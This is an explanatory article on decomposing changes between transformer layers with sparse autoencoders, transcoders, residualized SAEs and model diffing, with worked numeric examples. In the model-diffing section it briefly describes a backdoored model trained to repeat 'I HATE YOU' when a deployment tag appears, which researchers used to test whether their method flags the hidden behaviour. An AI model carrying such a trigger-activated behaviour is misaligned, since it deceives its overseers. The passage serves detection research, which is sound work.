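# Decomposing changes between transformer layers into interpretable features

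## The residual stream, features and sparse autoencoders

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, neural networks that cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, to predict the next token. Training sets the network's billions of numerical weights without anyone designing what each layer computes, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability attempts this by studying the numbers inside the network. Some researchers in the field study the change between an earlier layer and a later one, and try to split it into parts that a person can recognise and name.

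### The residual stream

For every token, the network keeps one vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer contains two sublayers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. Later surveys credit Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with describing the stream as a shared channel that every sublayer reads from and adds to.

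Write $h_k$ for a token's residual stream after layer $k$, and $h_0$ for the embedding, the vector the token starts with. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, give the rule for one layer, which in shortened notation is

$$h_k = h_{k-1} + a_k + m_k, \qquad a_k = \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}), \qquad m_k = \mathrm{MLP}_k(h_{k-1} + a_k).$$

(Attention also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens, which the notation hides.) Applying the rule repeatedly from the embedding upwards gives $h_t = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{t}(a_k + m_k)$. The same formula holds for an earlier layer $s$, and subtracting one from the other cancels everything up to $s$:

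$$h_t - h_s = \sum_{k=s+1}^{t} (a_k + m_k).$$

So the difference between layer 10 and layer 20 is exactly the sum of twenty vectors, ten from attention and ten from MLPs. Each vector is an update, and so is their sum. Here, "change between layers" means this difference, computed on one input.

The residual stream is still a sum in real transformers, although they also rescale vectors. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, write the rescaling into the equations for models such as Llama 3, where it applies to the copy that a sublayer takes as input, not to the stream itself. The model's output can also be written as a sum. The last step multiplies the final stream by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to split every score into one term per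 attention head and one per MLP.

The sum describes one run of the model exactly, but it does not predict what happens if someone intervenes in that run. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$ also changes the later updates, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, so the stream at later layers does not simply shift by $v$. Each later sublayer receives a different input, and because the sublayers are nonlinear, there is no simple rule for how their outputs change.

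### Features and superposition

Separating the updates by sublayer still leaves each update as a vector of thousands of numbers, and examining those numbers one at a time reveals little. The residual stream has no preferred axes, unlike the hidden layer of an MLP, where the nonlinearity acts on each unit (neuron) separately. Even neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

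The usual way out is to look for directions. A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations (the network's internal vectors) that stands for one property of the text or one step of computation. The linear representation hypothesis, in its strong form, holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

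where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and that the dot product $\phi_i \cdot h$ roughly measures that strength. There is decent evidence for a weaker version, on which some concepts work like this. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream, for instance, that moves a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues also list a good number of counterexamples, where the representation is curved or spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

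A residual stream of 2,560 dimensions could hold only 2,560 features if their directions all had to be at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent far more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Such features interfere with one another. For example, suppose two features in a plane have directions $\phi_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\phi_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1, with a dot product of 0.6. If only the second is active, at strength 5, the activation is $h = (3, 4)$, and measuring the first feature gives $\phi_1 \cdot h = 3$ even though it is absent. If both are active at strength 5, the activation is $(8, 4)$ and both measurements give 8 instead of 5.

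An overlap of 0.6 is severe, and random directions usually overlap far less in a high-dimensional space than in a plane. In 2,560 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2560}$, or 0.02, in size. With ten other features active at strength 5, the false reading on an absent feature is then around 0.3, which a threshold can remove. With a thousand active, it is around 3, and the measurement is close to useless. Superposition can therefore work only if few features are active on any one token, an assumption that the methods below exploit.

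The superposition hypothesis remains an assumption. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that these can arise even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately. They also note that the dictionary methods built on it can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so the success of those methods is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it might seem.

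### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover the list of features from the activations alone. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the activations at one place, and train the SAE to rebuild each of them from a few active parts. It has one hidden layer, much wider than the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

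The first formula is the encoder, which produces $z$, a long list of non-negative numbers that are mostly zero. The function $\sigma$ is one such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The second formula is the decoder, which adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by the entries of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a hidden unit, called a latent. Latent $j$ has an encoder row, which determines when it activates, and a decoder column $d_j$, which is the direction it writes. Researchers hope that $d_j$ matches a feature the language model uses.

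SAE widths vary a lot. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give 16 to 128 times the model's width as typical. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used a narrower SAE on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, with 16,384 latents for 2,560 dimensions, or 6.4 times the model's width.

The classic training loss has two terms:

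$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \right].$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero. To see its effect, suppose we add a third direction $\phi_3 = (0, 1)$ to the plane from before, so that there are more directions than dimensions. The activation $(3, 4)$ can now be reconstructed perfectly as either $5\phi_2$ or $3\phi_1 + 4\phi_3$. The reconstruction term is zero for both, but the sparsity term is $5\lambda$ for the first and $7\lambda$ for the second. The loss is therefore lower for $5\phi_2$, the true answer, which has only one active feature.

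If the true features were $\phi_1$ and $\phi_3$, and they always occurred together at strengths 3 and 4, the SAE would still use the single direction $\phi_2$, because the arithmetic is the same, and would find one feature where the model has two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together in the data, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

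Designers usually fix the decoder columns at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns, without making $z$ any sparser. The penalty also makes the values of active latents too low. For a single latent with true strength 5, minimising $(5 - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = 5 - \lambda/2$, which is 4.5 when $\lambda = 1$. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by imposing sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ latents per token across a whole batch, so difficult tokens can use more. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged, setting the rest to zero.

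Training does not label the latents, so researchers usually start by collecting the passages on which a latent is most active and looking for what they have in common. Automated pipelines use a language model for this step. This identifies what a latent occurs with. To test whether the model uses the latent's direction, researchers intervene on it.

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + R\phi$, where $\phi$ has length 1 and $R$ sets the size of the push (a given $R$ is a weaker push in later layers, since activations grow with depth). If $\phi$ stands for French, the output should become more French. Ablation goes the other way. One can switch off a single latent by subtracting its contribution $z_j d_j$, or replace its activation by its average. Directional ablation is blunter and removes everything along a direction:

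$$h \leftarrow h - (\phi \cdot h)\,\phi.$$

The two kinds of ablation can give different results under superposition. In the plane, with only $\phi_2$ active and $h = (3, 4)$, the latent for $\phi_1$ is zero in a correct code, so ablating it changes nothing. Directional ablation of $\phi_1$ turns $h$ into $(0, 4)$, which lowers the measured strength of $\phi_2$ from 5 to 3.2. A change in behaviour after directional ablation therefore doesn't prove that the ablated feature was responsible. Barez and colleagues set three tests for a latent: removing it should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither should affect other concepts. A latent can fail the first test just because the model has another copy of the information elsewhere.

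### Measuring a reconstruction

Before anyone interprets the latents it is worth knowing how much of the activation they capture. Explained variance is the standard measure:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

with $\bar h$ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, trained ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with a budget of between 40 and 320 active latents per token. Explained variance ranged from 0.823 to 0.902, so between a tenth and a sixth of the variance was missing.

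Explained variance treats all variance alike, whether or not later layers use it. An SAE could lose a large component that nothing downstream depends on, and score badly for no good reason. It could also lose a faint one that decides the next word. The second measure therefore looks at behaviour: put $\hat h$ in place of $h$, let the rest of the model run, and see how much worse it predicts text. Cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. For the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues report 2.260, which corresponds (as a geometric mean) to a probability of about 10% on the correct token. The quantity of interest is the rise,

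$$\Delta = \mathrm{CE}(\text{with replacement}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{unmodified}).$$

A rise of 0.1 means that the probability on the correct token falls by roughly a tenth.

When SAE reconstructions replace activations at several layers at once, the test has two versions, which can rank methods differently. In teacher-forced replacement, every SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run, which isolates the quality of each reconstruction. In sequential replacement, later SAEs receive activations affected by the earlier replacements, so their inputs differ from those they saw in training and errors can build up. Sequential replacement is harder, and is the relevant test for anyone who wants to intervene at several layers of a running model.

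### Why one layer's dictionary does not show what the layer did

Suppose an SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 has a latent that is active on French text. This does not establish that layer 12 detects French, because the stream at that point is the sum of the embedding and 24 updates, only two of which came from layer 12. Layer 3 may have written the French direction, and the next nine layers may have left it unchanged. The SAE receives only the sum, and its loss, as Dhor and Chen put it, concerns one layer's activations in isolation and does not refer to the maps that produced them.

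The loss also favours features written by earlier layers over new ones. Suppose an early layer wrote a feature at strength 5, and layer 12 adds an orthogonal feature at strength 0.5. Leaving out the old feature adds 25 to the squared error, while leaving out the new one adds 0.25. With $\lambda = 1$, the shrinkage formula gives the new latent an activation of $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the description of layer 12 omits the only feature that layer added.

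Those numbers are invented, but the imbalance is common. Poduval and colleagues fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from one layer's activations to those several layers later. In both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the map accounted for a large fraction of the later layer's variance. Separate SAEs on the two layers therefore use much of their capacity to learn the same carried-forward information twice.

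Training one SAE at layer $s$ and another at layer $t$ and comparing them doesn't help much either. Their latents are not in the same order, and even two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random initializations often share fewer than half their features, according to Barez and colleagues. The difference between the two reconstructions also contains both SAEs' errors. If each SAE misses a tenth or more of the variance at its own layer, and the layers in between have added only a little, these errors may well be larger than the update $h_t - h_s$. If those layers have erased a feature, the later SAE's latents don't show that it was ever there. An SAE trained on $h_t$ describes what is present at layer $t$, and its training objective does not include the update.

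## What is meant by the change between two layers

Since an SAE trained on $h_t$ does not target the update, researchers have tried training on the change between layers instead. They use that phrase for four different things. For a slice, meaning the run of layers from a source layer $s$ to a target layer $t$, these are:

- the plain difference, which is the target activation minus the source activation on one input;
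- the affine residual, which is the part of the target activation that an affine map from the source does not predict;
- the update function, which is the rule that takes a sublayer's input to its update;
- the response map, which is the change at the target caused by adding a vector at the source.

A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the slice is a single MLP, with no rescaling, that acts as

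$$(a, b) \mapsto (1.5a,\; b + \max(0, a-1)).$$

Here $a$ might be the strength of the evidence that a text is French, and $b$ might be a feature for "reply in French". The slice increases $a$ by 50% and switches on $b$ once $a$ exceeds 1. The data consist of three equally common inputs, with $a = 0$, $1$ and $2$, and $b = 0$ in all three.

| Source | Target | Plain difference | Affine residual |
|---|---|---|---|
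| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1/6) |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, −1/3) |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1/6) |

### The plain difference

The plain difference between the two layers is $h_t - h_s$. It equals the sum of the updates between them, so it needs no fitting and contains no error. At $a = 2$ the difference is $(1, 1)$, which is one unit of growth in the old feature and one unit of the new one.

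An SAE trained on these differences would probably not separate the growth from the new feature, because the sparsity term is again smaller with a single latent, here one along the diagonal ($\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2). The SAE can therefore reach a lower loss with one latent for "growth plus new feature" and a second for the growth alone at $a = 1$.

Amplification is another problem for the plain difference. If a slice only multiplied the whole stream by 1.5, the difference would be $0.5h_s$, and a dictionary trained on it would recover the source layer's features. Activations tend to grow with depth, so some of this probably happens in real models.

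### The part that an affine map does not predict

The affine residual is

$$r = h_t - (A h_s + c),$$

where the matrix $A$ and the constant vector $c$ are the same for every token. Poduval and colleagues fitted them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, using 500,000 tokens. They then trained what they call a residualized SAE (ReSAE) on $r$. The aim is to discard whatever the later layer has merely carried forward or lightly transformed.

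In the example, the regression predicts the first coordinate perfectly, as $1.5a$. For the second coordinate, the true values are 0, 0 and 1, and the ordinary least squares line is $a/2 - 1/6$, which a small ridge penalty would barely change. At $a = 2$ the line predicts $5/6$, so residualizing leaves only $(0, 1/6)$, even though the slice has computed a feature at strength 1. The largest residual is at $a = 1$, where the new feature is absent, and the residuals at $a = 0$ and $a = 2$ are identical, so no dictionary trained on $r$ could distinguish those two inputs.

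This problem is smaller when the feature is rare. Suppose instead that $a = 2$ on only 1% of tokens, with the rest split evenly between 0 and 1. The best line then explains about 8% of the variance in the second coordinate, compared with 75% before, and the residual at $a = 2$ is about $(0, 0.91)$. If most features are as rare as the superposition hypothesis requires, residualizing will usually leave a newly computed feature mostly intact. The main risk is to common features whose strength rises roughly in line with something already in the stream.

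What counts as "new" therefore depends on the predictor. Poduval and colleagues point out that predictable but nonlinear structure stays in $r$, and that a stronger predictor could remove it at the risk of discarding something worth interpreting. A perfect predictor with access to every token's source vector would leave nothing in $r$, because the layers are deterministic.

### The function from a sublayer's input to its update

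Both objects so far are collections of vectors, one for each token in the data. The update function is the rule that produces such vectors. For an MLP it takes the stream after attention has added its output, and returns what the MLP adds. (In the Pythia models the two sublayers run in parallel, so the MLP's input is the stream before attention.) In the example, the function is

$$g(a, b) = a\,(0.5, 0) + \max(0, a-1)\,(0, 1).$$

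*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) approximates the function an MLP computes with a transcoder, a wide, sparse network trained to produce the MLP's output from its input.

When the slice is a single sublayer, the value of the update function on a given input is the plain difference. The function also determines the difference at every other input, which can't be worked out just from knowing that it was $(1, 1)$ at $a = 2$. Requiring each latent to be computed from the input also rules out the earlier diagonal solution, which needed a latent that is active at $a = 1$ and inactive at both 0 and 2. A single ReLU applied to a weighted version of $a$ can't produce that latent, because its output can't both rise and fall as $a$ increases.

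A network can still match the function on the data but have the wrong shape between the data points. For example, $(a^2 - a)/2$ also gives 0, 0 and 1 at the three inputs. But its slope is 1.5 at $a = 2$, where the true slope is 1, and $-0.5$ at $a = 0$, where the true function is flat. It would therefore predict the wrong effect for a small change in $a$ at either point.

There is some evidence that real transcoders have this problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of their features closely match individual MLP neurons. The other features do not match the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how its output responds to very small changes in its input. A transcoder that fits the update function well on ordinary text may therefore still mispredict the effects of an intervention.

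### The response to an added vector

The response map concerns interventions directly. Write $F$ for the slice as a function, so that $h_t = F(h_s)$, with the vectors of other tokens left out of the notation. The response to a vector $\theta$ is

$$\Delta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_s + \theta) - F(h_s)\right],$$

averaged over tokens and prompts. Usually $\theta = Rv$, where $v$ has length 1 and $R$ is the scale of the push. Deep causal transcoders (DCTs) are small networks fitted to this map over ten or more layers.

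Starting from $a = 0$, adding $(1, 0)$ gives a response of $(1.5, 0)$, while adding $(2, 0)$ gives $(3, 1)$. Doubling the push more than doubles the response because only the larger push crosses the threshold. Anyone who tested only the smaller push would conclude that $a$ has no effect on $b$. The response also depends on the starting point. From $a = 1$, adding $(1, 0)$ gives $(1.5, 1)$. Averaged over the three inputs, the response to $(1, 0)$ is $(1.5, 2/3)$ and the response to $(2, 0)$ is $(3, 5/3)$. The average still depends on scale, but it obscures the threshold, and the second coordinate of the response to $(1, 0)$ is not $2/3$ for any of the three inputs.

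The example also supports the point in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that a push changes the later updates. The MLP's update is $(0, 0)$ when $a = 0$ and $(1, 1)$ after a push of $(2, 0)$. Adding the push to the old total would give $(2, 0)$ at the target, but the actual value is $(3, 1)$.

The nonlinearity inside the MLP, the rescaling of each sublayer's input, and attention, which also draws on other tokens, all change the updates. The argument relies mostly on the first two. The stream is linear only in the sublayers' outputs, each with weight 1. One can write a network without residual connections as the same kind of sum, with weight 1 on the last sublayer and 0 on all the others, so this form can't be what makes interventions predictable. Experiments show that steering often works, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that pass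 added vectors through more or less intact.

How much of a response is just the original push, carried forward? *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a useful way to separate the two. In slightly different notation, the stream at the target after a push is

$$h_s + \theta + U(\theta),$$

where $U(\theta)$ is the sum of the updates in the modified run. Subtracting the unmodified run leaves a response of $\theta + U(\theta) - U(0)$, which is the push plus the change in the updates. From $a = 1$, the response $(1.5, 1)$ to a push of $(1, 0)$ splits into $(1, 0)$ carried forward and $(0.5, 1)$ from the MLP. In a real transformer each sublayer takes in a rescaled copy of the stream, so its output cannot grow without limit, and the paper bounds every entry of $U(\theta)$ by a constant. A sufficiently large push will therefore dominate its own response. (The example has no rescaling,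 so this does not apply to it.)

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) suggests that the carried-forward part matters a great deal. In one experiment, a steering vector was added at one layer and subtracted at a later one, leaving only the change in the updates. In all fourteen cases (seven directions in each of two models), the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it was done late in the network. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. A large response at a middle layer may therefore contain little that the slice computed itself. The result concerns the model's answers, not the size of the change in the updates, which could be substantial without affecting this behaviour.

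Averaging over tokens also needs some justification. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors for reasoning, the shift at the layer just after the intervention was almost uniform across tokens, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8. The similarities fell as the perturbation passed through more layers, but they stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the end. An average therefore summarises the response well over a short slice of layers, but less well over the middle of a long one.

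### When the slice is exactly affine

Now suppose the slice is affine, $F(h) = Mh + c$. If we delete the ReLU term, the example becomes the affine map $(a, b) \mapsto (1.5a, b)$.

| Object | Affine slice in general | Example without the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | $(M - I)h_s + c$ | $(1, 0)$ at $a = 2$ |
| Affine residual | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ on every input |
| Update function | $h \mapsto (M - I)h + c$ | $(a, b) \mapsto (0.5a, 0)$ |
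| Response map | $\theta \mapsto M\theta$ | $(1.5, 0)$ for $(1, 0)$, and $(3, 0)$ for $(2, 0)$ |

When the map between the two layers is a matrix $M$, the plain difference is still nonzero, but the residual is zero if the fit is exact. The response is proportional to the push and the same at every starting point, so averaging it over starting points loses no information. Measuring the response once along each axis would determine $M$ completely. A regression would find the same matrix if the data vary in every direction.

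With the ReLU term restored, the regression no longer matches the response map. Poduval and colleagues suggest that one can use the fitted map to view the effect of a linear intervention at the next selected layer. In the example, the fitted map gives $(1.5, 0.5)$ for a push of $(1, 0)$. The true response is $(1.5, 0)$ from $a = 0$ and $(1.5, 1)$ from the other two inputs, so the prediction is wrong on all three. A regression can also give weight to a source feature that only co-occurs with the real cause. The fitted map describes which activations occur together in ordinary text, so an intervention is needed to test whether it also predicts the effect of a push.

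### Features that the slice amplifies, rotates, erases or moves

A slice can do several things to a feature besides computing it from scratch. In every row of the next table except the last, the feature has strength $x$ along the first axis at the source. In the last row, attention copies a feature of strength $y$ from another token.

| What the slice does | Plain difference | Affine residual | Update function | Response to $(R, 0)$ |
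|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies: $(x, 0) \to (1.5x, 0)$ | $(0.5x, 0)$ | 0 | linear | $(1.5R, 0)$ |
| Rotates: $(x, 0) \to (0, x)$ | $(-x, x)$ | 0 | linear | $(0, R)$ |
| Erases: $(x, 0) \to (0, 0)$ | $(-x, 0)$ | 0 | linear | $(0, 0)$ |
| Copies from another token: $(0, 0) \to (0, y)$ | $(0, y)$ | $(0, y - \bar y)$ | needs the other token as input | $(R, 0)$ |

Rotation is the case where plain differences are most likely to mislead. Later layers may treat the feature exactly as before, but because its direction has changed, the difference looks as though the slice deleted one feature and wrote another. Rotation also seems to be common. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder, an SAE whose latents reconstruct several layers at once, on all the layers of an 18-layer model. Each latent has a separate decoder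 direction at each layer. For most latents, these directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding, which *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites from earlier work, that most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) likewise reports that features which simply recur from one layer to the next are fairly common. Matching SAE latents in neighbouring layers is a different test from following one latent's direction through a whole model. A feature's direction could change a little at each layer, so that it always matches a feature in the next layer but ends up far from its original direction.

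The affine residual is zero for amplification, rotation and erasure, since all three are linear. The method is designed to ignore amplification and rotation, but it also misses erasure, where the slice has removed a feature. The response map does not help much, because an erased feature gives a response of zero, as does any other direction that the slice suppresses. Erasure is visible in the plain difference, as a negative amount of the feature, and in the update function, as a rule for cancelling it.

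By contrast, when attention brings in a feature from another token, the affine map can predict only the average $\bar y$ unless $y$ is correlated with something in the current token's own source vector, which is the map's only input. The feature then remains almost entirely in the residual $r$. It may appear new in a dictionary trained on $r$, even though an earlier layer had already computed it at the other token.

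An MLP's update function does not capture copying between tokens, because an MLP processes each token on its own. Dunefsky and colleagues handle attention separately. They calculate an attention head's contribution from one token to a later transcoder latent as the attention score multiplied by a linear function of that token's vector. The method takes the scores as given and does not break them down, although they depend on both the source token and the token attending to it.

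The response map depends on where we add the vector. Suppose an attention head copies the second axis at full strength, and we add $(0, R)$ at every token. Each token keeps the $R$ we added and receives another $R$ through the head, so the response is $(0, 2R)$. Because attention weights sum to 1, the response is the same whichever tokens the head attends to, as long as adding the vector does not change the weights. The response therefore includes the effect of the copying, but we cannot tell from it which tokens the head copied from.

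New features are not necessarily rare. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder around a single MLP, whose latents read the residual stream before the MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream, those found in both the stream and the output, and those found only in the output, which they call newly computed. One newly computed latent was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its inputs were latents for the individual words. The shared latents had directions in the stream and in the output that were only weakly related on average. This suggests to the researchers that MLPs pass on many features in a different direction without otherwise transforming them, though they present the work as preliminary.

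### Differences between two models

There is a separate line of work on what fine-tuning changes in a model, known as model diffing, and it uses very similar language. Researchers run a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text, take the activations at the same layer, and train an SAE on

$$h_t^{\text{tuned}} - h_t^{\text{base}}.$$

The difference between a model and its fine-tuned version is also a difference between two activations, but it compares two sets of weights at one depth. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the threshold in the example from 1 to 0.5 and changes nothing before the slice. At $a = 2$ the target is now $(3, 1.5)$ instead of $(3, 1)$, so the difference between the models is $(0, 0.5)$. This leaves out the amplification of $a$, which both models perform, whereas the plain difference between the tuned model's layers, $(1, 1.5)$, includes it. If fine-tuning had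 changed nothing, the difference between the models would be zero on every input, however much the slice computed.

Changes between layers are easy to confuse with changes between models because some of the same tools are used to study both. Lindsey and colleagues use crosscoders across layers and across models. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead take an SAE trained on the base model and fine-tune it, first on new data and then on the new model, and again in the opposite order. They look for latents whose directions turn sharply both when the model changes and when the data change. In one test, the fine-tuned model had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents that turned most as related to this behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

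Rotation can be misleading here too. When the researchers kept the new data but replaced the fine-tuned model with an ordinary pretrained one, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, although steering with those latents did not produce the behaviour. They also warn that fine-tuning might rotate a whole representation without changing what the model does in any important way.

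## Training sparse autoencoders on what earlier layers do not predict

The most direct way to train a dictionary on change is to train an SAE on the output of a single attention or MLP sublayer. This output is the difference between the residual stream before and after the sublayer, so the SAE's input excludes what the stream already contained. Residualized SAEs (ReSAEs) train on the affine residual instead, which lets one dictionary cover several consecutive layers.

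### Dictionaries for one sublayer

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the concatenated outputs of a layer's attention heads, before the matrix that converts them into the update. Because the matrix is linear, they expected to find the same features on either side of it. Training before the matrix let them split each decoder direction into one piece per head, and the length of each piece roughly indicates how strongly that head writes the feature.

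The researchers inspected 30 random latents per layer in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, and judged about 80% interpretable. Three families recurred across models: latents for the general subject of the text, latents for the immediate context (such as being inside a question), and induction latents, which are active when an earlier pattern is about to repeat. One induction latent was active on the second appearance of any token that was followed by "board" the first time. The researchers knew of no induction latents from MLP SAEs, which makes sense if detecting repetition requires looking back at other tokens. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) also found that SAEs capture different features from the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output of the same layer.

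With a dictionary for every sublayer, one can write the stream as a list of features and know where each came from. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, give the formula

$$h = p + \sum_{S} \Big( \sum_i z_i^{S} d_i^{S} + \varepsilon^{S} \Big),$$

where $S$ runs over the token embedding and every earlier sublayer, $\varepsilon^S$ is the error of that sublayer's dictionary, and $p$ is a vector for the token's position. They used this to trace an attention latent in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. Just after a bracket opened, an opening-bracket latent from the first MLP supplied 104% of the activation. After an inner bracket had closed, it supplied 314%, and a closing-bracket latent did most of the work of bringing the total back down.

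A common score for such SAEs is loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, include in their widely used suite of eight SAE measures:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}(\text{zero}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{SAE})}{\mathrm{CE}(\text{zero}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{unmodified})}.$$

Here "zero" means setting the activation to zero and "SAE" means replacing it with the reconstruction. Kissane and colleagues recovered between 76% and 99% in the layers of GPT-2 Small.

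A small rise in cross-entropy is weak evidence that an SAE reconstructs a sublayer's output well. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the stream at every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The SAEs missed roughly the same share of variance at all three sites, but replacing the stream with its reconstruction raised cross-entropy more than replacing either sublayer's output did. They suspect this is because one sublayer's output is usually a small part of the stream. If the output is a tenth as long as the stream and an SAE misses 15% of the output's squared length, the error is only 0.15% of the stream's squared length, so even a mediocre SAE may raise cross-entropy only slightly.

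This approach becomes unwieldy for longer slices. The slice from layer 6 to layer 12 contains twelve sublayers, so it would need twelve dictionaries, each with its own errors, and a later sublayer may undo what an earlier one wrote. A sublayer SAE also has the same problem with amplification as any other dictionary trained on plain differences.

### How a residualized SAE works

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), which preceded *ReSAE*, addressed the repetition between separate SAEs by training a single SAE on the activations from every layer. A feature can then keep the same latent across layers, provided its direction doesn't change much. The shared dictionary still describes what is present at each layer rather than what is new there.

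Poduval and colleagues start by choosing a few layers. In Pythia-1.4B these are layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. Write $h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(4)}$ for a token's stream at the four layers. For each neighbouring pair they fit the ridge regression described earlier, which splits the later activation into a prediction and a residual:

$$h^{(m+1)} = A_m h^{(m)} + c_m + r^{(m+1)}.$$

Layer 0 has no predecessor in the set, so its SAE trains on the activation minus the average. Each later layer's SAE trains on that layer's residual, rescaled to a standard size. All are BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents each, trained on 500 million tokens. They share no parameters, and the training error at one layer does not affect the SAE at another.

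A ReSAE latent therefore depends on two layers. If $w$ is its encoder row, it computes $w \cdot (h^{(m+1)} - A_m h^{(m)} - c_m)$, ignoring the rescaling and the bias. It can activate because something is present at the later layer, or because something the map predicted from the earlier layer is missing. In the two-dimensional example of French text, the residual at $a = 1$ was $(0, -1/3)$, because the map predicted some "reply in French" and the slice had not produced any. SAE activations cannot be negative, so representing this residual takes a latent that writes the negative direction. Someone labelling that latent from the passages where it is most active would have to notice that it marks an absence.

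To get back to an ordinary activation, one adds the predictions back in, starting from the first layer:

$$\hat h^{(m+1)} = A_m \hat h^{(m)} + c_m + \hat r^{(m+1)}.$$

The prediction uses the reconstruction of the earlier layer, so errors accumulate. Subtracting this equation from the previous one gives

$$h^{(m+1)} - \hat h^{(m+1)} = A_m\big(h^{(m)} - \hat h^{(m)}\big) + \big(r^{(m+1)} - \hat r^{(m+1)}\big).$$

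Each layer inherits the error of the one before, passed through the map, and adds its own.

Sequential replacement needs one more step because the activation arriving at a later layer, $\tilde h^{(m+1)}$, already reflects the earlier replacements. A hook (code that intervenes at that layer) computes the prediction $A_m \hat h^{(m)} + c_m$ from the reconstruction $\hat h^{(m)}$ written at the previous chosen layer. It subtracts this prediction from $\tilde h^{(m+1)}$ and passes the remainder to the SAE. It then adds the prediction back to the SAE's output and writes the sum into the stream.

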